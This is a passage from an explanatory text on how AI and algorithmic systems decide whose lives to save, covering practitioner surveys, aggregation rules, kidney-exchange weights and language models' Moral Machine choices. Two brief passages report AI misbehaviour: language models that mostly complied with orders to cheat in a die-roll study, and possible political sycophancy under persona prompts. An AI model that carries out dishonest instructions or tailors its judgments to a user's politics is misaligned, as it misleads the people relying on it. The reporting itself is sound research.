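There is less evidence about politics. The clearest figure comes from *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), in which 52% of the AI practitioners surveyed leaned liberal, compared with 26% of a sample matched to the US population. But 156 of the 175 practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. Women made up 40% of the practitioners, more than twice their share among American developers. People who volunteer for a survey about responsible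 AI may well be more liberal than their colleagues, so 52% is a poor estimate for the industry.

### What practitioners value

Jakesch and colleagues studied whether people who build AI have the same priorities as those affected by it. After removing inattentive respondents, they compared 140 practitioners with 516 members of the public and 607 crowdworkers, who do small online jobs such as labelling data. Each person picked the five most important of twelve values. They then rated values for particular systems, such as a clinic's program for predicting disease, and said which value should take priority when two conflicted.

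Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most of the values less important than the public did. For safety, the gap was about 6% of the rating scale after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, politics and several other traits.

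Neither age nor politics predicted how important people thought safety was, but liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness ahead of performance. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that the larger share of liberals among practitioners explains about 27% of their different view of fairness. The smaller share of women and Black respondents among practitioners explains about 15% of their lower ratings overall.

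Most of the gap between practitioners and the public therefore has some other cause, perhaps the work or the way the researchers recruited practitioners. If the work is the cause, a company could hire a team that matched the population by sex, ethnicity and politics, and the team's priorities could still differ from the public's.

Fairness in this survey meant treating everyone equally and making the system work equally well for all. A team that cares about fairness has reason to object to weights based on age and to a detector that misses more children than adults. But nobody in the survey had to choose between lives, and a person can value fairness highly and still save the child when forced to choose. Ratings also don't show how people reason when their values conflict, so *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) followed up with interviews of practitioners who work on AI agents.

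No published study appears to have tested whether programmers' own age or politics changes which lives their systems save. Many people believe it does. Leventhal (2018), in *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, expressed this belief in the heading "The programmers are just as important as what's being programmed", but the text below it discusses the developing countries missing from the Moral Machine's data. It quotes two executives of Fusemachines, a company that looks for AI talent in such countries, who warn that software built and tested in rich countries may not suit the roads of Kathmandu.

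### How much a team's make-up could matter

Without a direct test, the gaps between Moral Machine groups give a rough idea. Suppose a team's decision is the average of its members' preferences, and a share p of the members belong to group A:

team average = p × (average of group A) + (1 − p) × (average of group B)

If one group's share of the team, p, rises from one half to nine tenths, the team's average moves by 0.4 times the gap between the groups. Men who used the Moral Machine spared women in about 54% of choices, and women did so in about 60%. A team that is half male would average 57%, and a team that is nine-tenths male would average 54.6%. The table applies the same calculation to politics, where only upper limits are available.

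| Groups compared | Gap (percentage points) | Shift in the team's average |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, on sparing women | 6 | 2.4 |
| Most conservative and most progressive quarters, probable upper limit | 15 | 6 |
| The same quarters, largest gap the published figures allow | 25 | 10 |

Even the largest shift, ten points, would only reduce the preference for the young from 75% to 65%, not reverse it. The political rows are also for teams whose members all come from one of the two extreme quarters, which is unlikely in a real team.

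A small shift can still change what a car does in particular cases. In the earlier case of the child and the 80-year-old, the car's choice changed once the child's weight exceeded 4/3. If one group of programmers wanted a weight of 1.5 for the child and another wanted 1.3, an evenly split team would settle on 1.4, and the car would endanger the 80-year-old. If nine tenths of the team came from the second group, the weight would be 1.32, just below 4/3, and the car would endanger the child instead. The two cars would act differently only when the risk to the 80-year-old was between 1.32 and 1.4 times the risk to the child, so they would behave identically in nearly every emergency.

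In a small team, chance matters more than any of this. Suppose that programmers' views have the same invented spread as the users' in an earlier example: half always spare the younger side and half ignore age, for an average of 75%. A company now hires five of these programmers at random:

| Members who always spare the younger side | Team average | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 60% | 16% |
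| 2 | 70% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 31% |
| 4 | 90% | 16% |
| 5 | 100% | 3% |

Three in eight teams would be at least 15 points away from the overall average. Two teams hired from the same pool would differ by 12 points on average, which is more than the largest shift in the previous table and five times the shift for sex. Asking the five members of a team for their views would help predict how the team would rank lives more than looking up their ages and party membership would.

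This changes as the number of people grows, because individual differences cancel out while differences between groups remain. With the same invented spread, the typical chance deviation is 11 points for a team of five, 2.5 points for 100 people and less than one point for 1,000. At about 100 people, the chance deviation is as large as the effect of a mostly male workforce. So the make-up of the whole industry could matter even if the make-up of one team hardly does, especially if every carmaker recruits from the same universities.

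The calculation assumes that team members form their opinions independently and that each counts equally. If one senior engineer sets the weight and the others go along, the result depends on one person's opinion, and chance matters even more.

Researchers could run the missing test fairly cheaply by asking programmers from two groups to set the weights for the same simulated car, then comparing whom the cars hit. If the programmers varied as much as those in the example, the researchers would need about 270 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap.

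### From an opinion to a product

A programmer who thinks that children should count for more still needs other people to accept the idea. Managers decide what the team works on and how much hard braking passengers will put up with. Company lawyers would notice a file that gives a child a weight of 1.5 and a pensioner a weight of 1, because the pensioner's family could use it in court. Regulators can forbid such a weight. Customers also influence the decision, since the participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys preferred to buy cars that protect their passengers, whatever they thought of the morality. Celso de Melo, who studies human behaviour towards machines at the US Army Research Laboratory, expects government, manufacturers and the people in control of the machines to share such decisions, as he said in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines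 Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

These people can only object to what they notice. A weight in a formula is easy to see, but it is harder to notice that a dataset has no label for children or that a test reports one average for all pedestrians. Programmers probably have the most influence over these less visible technical choices, which their managers may not recognise as choices about whose life to protect.

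Programmers may not think very hard about them either. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of instructing a machine to do a task in which people could earn more by lying. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned between one and six cents per roll, depending on the number reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some of those using a machine had to write down which number it should report for each roll. Others chose a set of examples to train it on, or turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

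About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote explicit rules, 50% among those who picked training data and 15% among those who set a goal. A second study, which let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without spelling it out.

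The 15% probably overstates the effect, because the researchers counted every dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partly dishonest. That choice doesn't affect the difference between rules and training data. The participants were ordinary Americans who could earn cents by cheating, not engineers working on safety, so the experiment offers only an analogy. If the analogy holds, a programmer who would never write a lower weight for pensioners into the code might accept training data that has the same effect.

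The same researchers also found that when people wrote orders to cheat fully, about half of the human assistants who received them refused and reported honestly, although they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4 and three other language models of its time mostly complied. A programmer whose manager asks for an objectionable ranking is in the position of the human assistants, and might refuse.

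### Programming a car and driving it

The surveys of the public mostly asked what a car should do. The same person may answer differently as a programmer than as a driver, because a programmer decides in advance.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied this in five experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Their dilemma did not involve anybody's death. As Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, explains, participants chose between running the car's air conditioning for their own comfort and leaving it off for the sake of the environment. Some made the choice directly as they went along, and others programmed a car to make it for them. The programmers cooperated more. This was still true when they could reprogram the car during the experiment, and in an abstract version of the game with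 no car in it. The researchers' explanation is that the immediate selfish reward is less prominent when people decide ahead of time. They had expected the opposite, because earlier work on human intermediaries suggested that acting through a representative makes people more selfish.

*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation when people program the car in advance. But the effect depends on the task. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) had 115 groups of four play a game in which each group had to pay 80 coins into a common pot over ten rounds or risk losing everything its members had left. Some players decided each round themselves, while others programmed an agent at the start and could not change it during the game. When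 players could pay in only 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, groups with programmed agents contributed more but reached the target no more often. When players could pay in any whole number from 0 to 4, programming did not significantly increase contributions, and groups with programmed agents reached the target less often than groups that played for themselves, 91% of which succeeded. Some groups with programmed agents narrowly missed the target because nobody could make a small final adjustment. A car's programmers face a similar difficulty, since they can't revise a weight during an accident.

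The evidence is thinner for decisions about lives. The review *Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G* mentions an experiment in which people who programmed a car were more willing than people who drove a simulator to endanger the car's occupants instead of pedestrians. This fits the idea that deciding in advance makes people less selfish.

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), participants programmed their own car either to hit a wall, endangering themselves, or to drive into five pedestrians. Most chose the wall, though fewer did so as the risk to the driver rose. In one experiment, they could set the level of risk to the pedestrians at which the car should switch to the wall. They set this threshold higher when their own risk was higher, but it rose more slowly than their own risk. Somebody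 who counted all six lives equally would switch once each pedestrian's risk passed a fifth of the driver's. Participants also tended to copy what they believed other owners had programmed, which is one reason to doubt that members of a real team form their opinions independently. Nobody drove the car, so the study can't show whether programming it changed participants' choices.

In all these experiments, participants programmed machines that acted on their behalf. An engineer at a car company does not ride in the customer's car and so has no selfish reward to resist. None of the experiments varied the age or status of the people at risk. The results give some reason to expect programmers to protect the larger number, but they do not indicate whether programmers would favour the young more or less than drivers do.

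### How people judge the engineers

People may also hold programmers to a stricter standard. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless somebody diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner. The researchers described the scene in four ways and asked whether diverting the train, or programming a robot to divert it, was permissible and whether the person or robot should divert it.

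| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the robot and the repairman about equally. Mentioning that engineers had programmed the robot lowered support for the sacrifice by ten points. Support was 13 points lower when the question was about the engineers themselves, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The evidence that people judge engineers more strictly than a human at the scene is weaker, since that gap was under eight points (p = 0.058). Familiarity with AI made no detectable difference to the answers.

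Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Some people who would accept a single act may still reject programming a robot to do it, because programming turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future case. Others may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Among participants who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% explained their answers mainly by arguing that robots lack moral agency.

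Support fell, but almost two thirds still wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice. The Moral Machine asked users what a car should do without drawing attention to the people who would program it. If the same drop occurs with cars, its results overstate how many people want engineers to program those choices. Chen and Xie varied only who was being judged, and the stakes were always four lives against one, so support for a rule that favours the young might fall by more or less.

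### The Seattle dialysis committee

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle had the direct power over lives that people now worry programmers might have. In 1960, Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, had developed a tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so that a dialysis machine could clean the blood of people with failed kidneys for years. Without treatment they died, but the city's new dialysis centre had room for only a few. Doctors first ruled out the patients they considered medically unsuitable. The county medical society then had a committee of seven anonymous volunteers choose among the rest. The committee members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

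The journalist Shana Alexander described their meetings in *Life* magazine in November 1962. On the doctors' advice, the committee did not consider children or anyone over 45, which ruled out many patients before the members compared any. They also excluded people from other states, because Washington's taxpayers had helped pay for the research. For the remaining patients, they considered sex, marriage and dependants, income and savings, education, occupation, emotional stability, past achievements and future promise. They treated one man's church work as evidence of good character.

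The psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier made the best-known criticism in 1968, when they described "the bourgeoisie sparing the bourgeoisie". They argued that the members judged patients by their own middle-class values, which favoured Sunday school and the Red Cross, and that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have had no chance. Sanders and Dukeminier relied on press accounts, and nobody gave the same files to a different committee, such as one of dockworkers and artists, to see whether it would choose differently. Still, the criteria support their argument, since income, education and a respectable occupation all favour people who resemble a banker or a lawyer.

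The critics objected to what the members had in common, although a banker and a labour leader probably disagreed about much of politics and the medical society may have thought the mixture was fair. The team calculation can't detect this kind of problem, because a value that every member shares produces no gap between them, however far it is from what people outside the group believe. A team of programmers could likewise be balanced by sex and politics and still agree on something that most pedestrians would reject.

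In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to nearly everyone with kidney failure, which left such committees little to decide.

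## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

The seven members of the Seattle dialysis committee used their own values to decide who lived. Asking millions of people would reduce the influence of any small group's values, but those millions disagree, and a car or a triage program needs a single answer. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Different rules can produce different decisions from the same preferences, so whoever picks the rule also affects whom the machine saves.

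### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thinks engineers can't avoid moral decisions by having the machine follow society's views, as some hope to, because society has no single view. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that designers must first settle whose views count (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). A vote can't settle these questions, because somebody has to decide who votes. American women, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

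A car that learns its driving style from its occupants takes account of their preferences but not those of pedestrians. Elections and most surveys leave out children, although about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks this may matter little if their parents have a say. The Swedish road-safety survey gives this some support, since parents of young children placed an especially high value on a 10-year-old's life. Few Moral Machine users were over 65, and older people had no group like parents to represent them there.

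The preferences researchers find depend on how they measure them. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car trained on her driving will learn to speed, while a car trained on her answers to a questionnaire will learn to save fuel. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present, which found annual discount rates from −6% to infinity. The discount rate affects any ranking of lives by years remaining. In the earlier case, where the child counts nearly eight times as much as the 80-year-old, discounting at 5% a year reduces the ratio to about 2.7.

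The choice of questions also limits what people can express. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that the Moral Machine's designers made an ethical choice by leaving out race.

Aggregation can fail even when everyone's views are clear. Suppose a car can go left, right or straight on, and three equally large groups rank the paths as follows:

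| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | right | straight |
| B | right | straight | left |
| C | straight | left | right |

Suppose a car can go left, right or straight. Two thirds of voters prefer left to right, two thirds prefer right to straight, and two thirds prefer straight to left. Whichever path the car takes, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Taking account of how strongly people feel could break the cycle, but then someone has to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

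### One vector per person, then an average

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that avoids such cycles. They meant it only for emergencies in which every technical way out has failed and the law doesn't dictate an answer. It works in four steps:

1. Collect choices. The researchers used 18.3 million Moral Machine decisions by 1.3 million people.
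2. Fit a *preference vector* to each person. This is a list of 23 weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls or whether the victims are crossing legally.
3. Average the 1.3 million vectors into one.
4. In an emergency, score each possible outcome with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest score.

The score and its link to a person's choices are:

score of an outcome = sum over features of (weight × amount of that feature)

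probability of choosing X over Z = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 69% and 2 gives 98%. In the second step, the software finds the weights that make a person's actual choices most probable. The first three steps happen in advance, so the car only has to multiply and add in the emergency.

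Noothigattu and colleagues also considered an electorate whose members all have the averaged weights, but whose judgements vary at random around them. They proved that the outcome with the highest score will win this electorate's vote, or tie for first, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome because a voter ranks it higher. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the designers don't have to choose between them.

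The proof pairs each ranking that puts the higher-scoring of two outcomes above the other with the same ranking after the two are swapped. At least as many imagined voters hold the original ranking as the swapped one, so a rule that meets the conditions can't choose the lower-scoring outcome and reject the higher-scoring one. Under two of the standard rules, the best outcome also remains the best when another becomes unavailable.

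However, the guarantee applies to the imagined electorate, not to the people who answered. Suppose four people choose whether to spare a younger or an older person, and nothing else differs between the two. One has a weight of 2 for youth and spares the younger person 98% of the time. The other three have a weight of −0.5 and spare the older person 69% of the time. The average weight is (2 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.125, so the car spares the younger person and 55% of the imagined electorate agrees, even though three of the four real people would usually spare the older one.

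Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. The researchers compared the averaged model with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases, and the two picked the same outcome 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This test shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the individual models are accurate. Each person gave about 14 answers, too few to determine the 23 weights in their model. In a simulation with only ten features and five options, models built from 30 answers per person picked the right winner 84% of the time, and models built from 100 answers did so 92% of the time.

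Noothigattu and colleagues expect many of the errors to cancel out across so many people. Some of them also tried the approach with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees took part, and many answered as many as 100 questions. The models of these participants predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The designers of the charity's system counted the views of far fewer people but measured those views much better.

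### Why averaging gives a minority less than its share

With two options, the vote used in the test is a simple majority vote, so the 98.2% also means that the averaged model almost always sides with the majority. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what a minority loses as a result.

They assumed two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same vector, and gave every vector the same length so that only its direction matters. An example with two features shows how the result arises. Each vector can be drawn as an arrow, where pointing right means favouring the larger group of victims and pointing up means favouring the younger group. The majority, 70% of the population, cares equally about numbers and youth, so its arrow points 45° above the horizontal. The other 30% care as much about numbers but favour older people, so their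 arrow points 45° below the horizontal, 90° from the majority's.

The average has a rightward part of 0.71 and an upward part of 0.7 × 0.71 − 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.28. It points about 22° above the horizontal, 23.2° away from the majority's arrow. If the differences between the two options are spread evenly over all directions, the minority's share of disputed cases is:

share = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority) = 23.2° / 90° = 25.8%

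The minority makes up 30% of the population but wins about 26% of the disputes. Its share falls as the groups move further apart:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's and hardly turns it. The car uses only the direction, so the shortening doesn't change what the car does. Averaging therefore does the least for the people who disagree most with the majority.

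Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real groups are not uniform, but argue that mixed groups don't remove the problem. Real emergencies are unlikely to be spread evenly over all directions, so the exact percentages apply only to the model. The Moral Machine data also provide some evidence of the problem. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compares a single model of everyone's preferences with several voting rules. In 84% of rounds, the single model made the same decision as approval voting, in which the option with the most supporters wins. Both agreed less often with five rules designed to give minorities a proportional say.

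### When people misstate their preferences

The examples so far assume that everybody answers honestly. If the majority knows what the minority will report, it can exaggerate until the average matches its true preference, and the minority then wins no disputes. In the 90° example, the majority would report an arrow 70° above the horizontal instead of its true 45°, as if it cared much more about youth than about numbers.

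Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can win every dispute by adjusting its report, whatever the minority reports. It therefore wins them all if the groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report. No such point exists if the groups are too strongly opposed, which for a 30% minority means that their preferences are at least 155° apart. If only that minority exaggerates, it gains a little, winning at most 28% of disputes when the groups are 90° apart and 17% when they are 150° apart.

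People can do this without organising, but they need to know the average and the size of each group. A visitor who answers 13 dilemmas on a website is unlikely to know either. A carmakers' association or a pensioners' group could find out and tell its members how to answer. People can also change the result without lying by changing who takes part. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* describes attempts to influence the views that a machine combines, and notes that some of these attempts may be good. A campaign to get more older people to answer could be a good one.

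Several other rules could replace the average:

- **Medians.** The designers could take the middle value of each weight, which removes any single person's reason to lie. But when 70% of people share the same weights, the middle value is always theirs, so the minority loses every dispute even if everyone is honest.
- **A random person.** The car could follow the preferences of one person drawn at random. A 30% minority would win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. Critics of this method object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else's views.
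- **Averaging angles.** With two groups, the designers could average the directions of the arrows instead of the arrows themselves. The car's arrow would then lie 27° from the majority's, and the minority would win exactly 30% of disputes. Exaggeration would pay even better, though: a minority at 90° that reported 150° would win half of them if the majority stayed honest.
- **Discussion.** Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile values that really conflict, and want people to debate them as well as vote.

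A fixed set of weights appeals to engineers because they can inspect and test it before release. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies how to set such weights so that a series of decisions is proportional. The method requires enough answers from each person to estimate that person's weights precisely, and the Moral Machine did not collect that many.

### Weights for a kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested how using public judgements would affect simulated patients. A kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the other two, which leaves one of those two without a transplant. Either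 swap produces two transplants, so an ordinary program's choice can depend on accidental details of its code.

The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Eighty named age as a factor that should count, and ten named it as one that should not. The question used age as its example, which probably led more people to say it should count. Behaviour that affects health was the next most common answer, followed by general health.

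Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Freedman and colleagues gave each type of patient a score p that best predicted the choices:

probability of choosing i over j = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

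| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

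Age mattered a great deal, but the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank still ranked above the 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. The top patient's score is about 14 times that of the 70-year-old who differs only in age, which means that about 93% of people would choose the younger one. Like AMCEs, the scores do not measure the value of a life.

The researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

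They ran 20 simulations of five years each. Both the ordinary program and the new one found matches for about 62% of patients. The ordinary program matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. The three types with the highest scores, all aged 30, were matched substantially more often under the new program, and the three with the lowest, all aged 70, were matched less often. Nearly all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, because there were usually enough partners for everyone else.

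Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with numbers between 1 and 0.993 in the same order, and the results hardly changed. When the scores are used to break ties, only their order matters. The method is therefore less sensitive to errors in the scores, but a minority whose answers shift the scores without changing the order has almost no effect. The researchers do not recommend using their weights on real patients, and say that doctors, patients and donors would need to help set them.

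### Different answers on different days

All these methods assume that a person's answer today is a good guide to their answer tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, six of which appeared in every session with the patients or their details in a different order. In the larger study, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

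When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. In three contested cases, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. With that much variation, two answers from the same person to the same contested case would differ about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

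People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain those answers. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and found that people were least consistent when their own weights rated the two patients about equally. The patients differed in years of life to be gained, not directly in age, so the study gives only indirect evidence about choices between young and old.

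The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having only 60 answers to learn from, since models of a simulated person who always answered consistently agreed only 89% of the time. Even so, models of the same person from different days differed almost as much as models of different people.

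If people waver at random, the effect largely cancels out when designers combine many people's answers. But people who waver lose influence in the system of Noothigattu and colleagues. When two options differ in one feature, someone who gives the same answer 99% of the time gets a weight of 2.3, and someone who gives it 86% of the time gets 1.1, so the steadier person counts about twice as much. The average treats hesitation as a weaker preference, even though a person who finds these choices hard may have thought about them more carefully.

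Some changes in people's answers may not be random, because people can change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines this using cases that people see twice in each session. If someone answers the same case differently within an hour, the cause is probably noise. If their answers agree within each session but change from one week to the next, they may have formed a new view, and designers would then have reason to use the latest answers instead of an average. Relying on language models could hide such doubts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), 17% of people's answers across 14 kidney cases went against the majority's choice, a far larger share than for any language model tested.

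### What an elderly minority gains or loses

Suppose the 30% minority in the two-arrow example consists of older people who want the car to favour their own age group. The table shows how they would do under each rule, both in all disputes and in those where the two groups of victims are the same size and differ only in age.

| Rule | All disputes won | Disputes about age alone won |
|---|---|---|
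| Average of vectors, honest answers | 26% | 0% |
| Average of vectors, both sides exaggerate | 0% | 0% |
| Median of each weight | 0% | 0% |
| Average of angles, honest answers | 30% | 0% |
| A new random person for each emergency | 30% | 30% |

If people report their preferences honestly and the car averages them, it still favours the young, but less strongly than the majority would like. The minority gets its way only when sparing the older group also saves more lives. If the car must hit either one child or one pensioner, it hits the pensioner every time. Averaging the angles has the same result, because any fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same case. If most real emergencies put one person against another, older people would benefit very little from either rule.

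Following the preferences of a new randomly chosen person in each emergency would save some pensioners, but some children would die instead. The study of concrete impartial rules suggests that many people would object. Choosing one person for the whole fleet would be worse for whichever side lost, since every car would follow that person's preferences in every accident.

The example probably exaggerates the conflict, because the road-safety surveys did not find that older people consistently favour older lives. If the groups' arrows were 30° apart, honest averaging would settle 29.6% of disputes in the minority's favour, which is almost its full share.

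Whose preferences are counted could then matter more than the rule for combining them. If older people made up 30% of the public but only 5% of those who answered, honest averaging at 90° would settle 3% of disputes in their favor, and drawing a random person would settle 5% in their favor. Designers could correct this by giving each older person's answer more weight, if enough of them had answered to represent the rest.

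In the kidney exchange, even full representation might not have helped older patients. Participants were 37 years old on average, and none was over 70. If 30% of them had been older people who always chose the 70-year-old over the 30-year-old when both were healthy and rarely drank, and the rest had answered as the actual participants did, the younger patient would still have been chosen in about 65% of those comparisons. That patient would still have ranked higher, so the program would still have favored them in a tie.

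## Language models asked to choose between lives

Freedman and colleagues' kidney-exchange program breaks ties with eight scores that anyone can read. A hospital that gave a language model the same choice would have no such list to read, because no programmer writes down a weight for a child or a pensioner. The model learns from vast amounts of text and then from raters who compare its answers, and its developer also trains it to follow company rules. Any of these can make it more likely to save some people than others. To find out whether and how a model ranks lives, researchers usually ask it to choose many times, as they do with people.

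### Persona prompts

Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2, all now outdated. They ran the scenarios once without extra instructions and then with *persona prompts*, which tell a model to answer as a given kind of person. The 14 personas formed seven opposing pairs that differed in age, sex, education, income, religion, culture or politics. One prompt told the model that it was a conservative person and should mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities.

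For each pair, the researchers calculated the nine AMCEs under both personas and measured the distance between them in the same way as for human groups. A distance of 0 means that the model's preferences were the same under both personas. The political pair affected GPT-4o most, with a distance of 0.48. This would change the share of choices by 24 percentage points if the whole difference lay in one preference, or by eight points for each preference if it were spread evenly over all nine.

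Much of the change concerned status. Without a persona, GPT-4o favoured people of higher status, as Moral Machine users did. It still did so with a conservative persona, but with a progressive persona it favoured people of lower status. Among human users, both conservatives and progressives favoured executives over homeless people, and answers overall differed less by politics than by age or gender.

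The progressive persona was also a poor imitation of progressives. Without a persona, GPT-4o's distance from the average of all human users was 0.85. With the progressive persona, its distance from progressive users was 1.16, the worst match of its 14 personas. Eight of the 14 left GPT-4o further from the matching human group than it was from the overall average without a persona. Personas helped GPT-3.5 more, reducing the distance for every group except conservatives.

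The personas are probably caricatures, because people who write about progressives and conservatives mostly write about what divides them. A model trained on that text may connect "progressive" with siding against the rich. The text contains much less about what progressives do when choosing between two groups of pedestrians. The experiment therefore shows how a political label affects a model, but it is weak evidence about people. A researcher who used the personas in place of a survey would conclude that left and right disagree about whether to save the executive, although they are on the same side in the human data.

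Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect could be a form of political sycophancy, in which a model adapts its answers to its user's politics. But they did not test this, because their prompts assigned the politics to the model and didn't mention a user. They also used only one wording for the persona prompts. The results for Llama 2 are especially weak, because it gave valid answers to 93% of scenarios without a persona but to only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person.

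### Larger models and longer reasoning

GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, was also the closest to human users when it had no persona. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto examined whether this is a general pattern, using 75 model configurations with between 270 million and a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human averages shrank with size:

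distance ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.10

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human averages (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79), and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounts for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human averages, especially if they were small. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but nearly all the models studied came out in 2024 or 2025. Takemoto used estimated sizes for the GPT and Claude models because their developers don't publish the actual figures.

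Takemoto treats a smaller distance from the human averages as better alignment with human preferences. This is true by definition, but whether closer alignment makes a model better depends on the preferences. Moral Machine users favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the status slider. A model that gave no weight to status would be further from the human averages than an otherwise identical model that shared the users' bias. Because the measure combines nine preferences, a larger model could come closer by giving more weight to either the number of lives or status.

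Many recent models can reason in text before answering, an option developers call a thinking mode. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared five frontier models' answers to 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, with this mode on and off.

| Model | Verdicts that changed with thinking | Average length of the reasoning (tokens, or word fragments) |
|---|---|---|
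| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9% | 2,639 |

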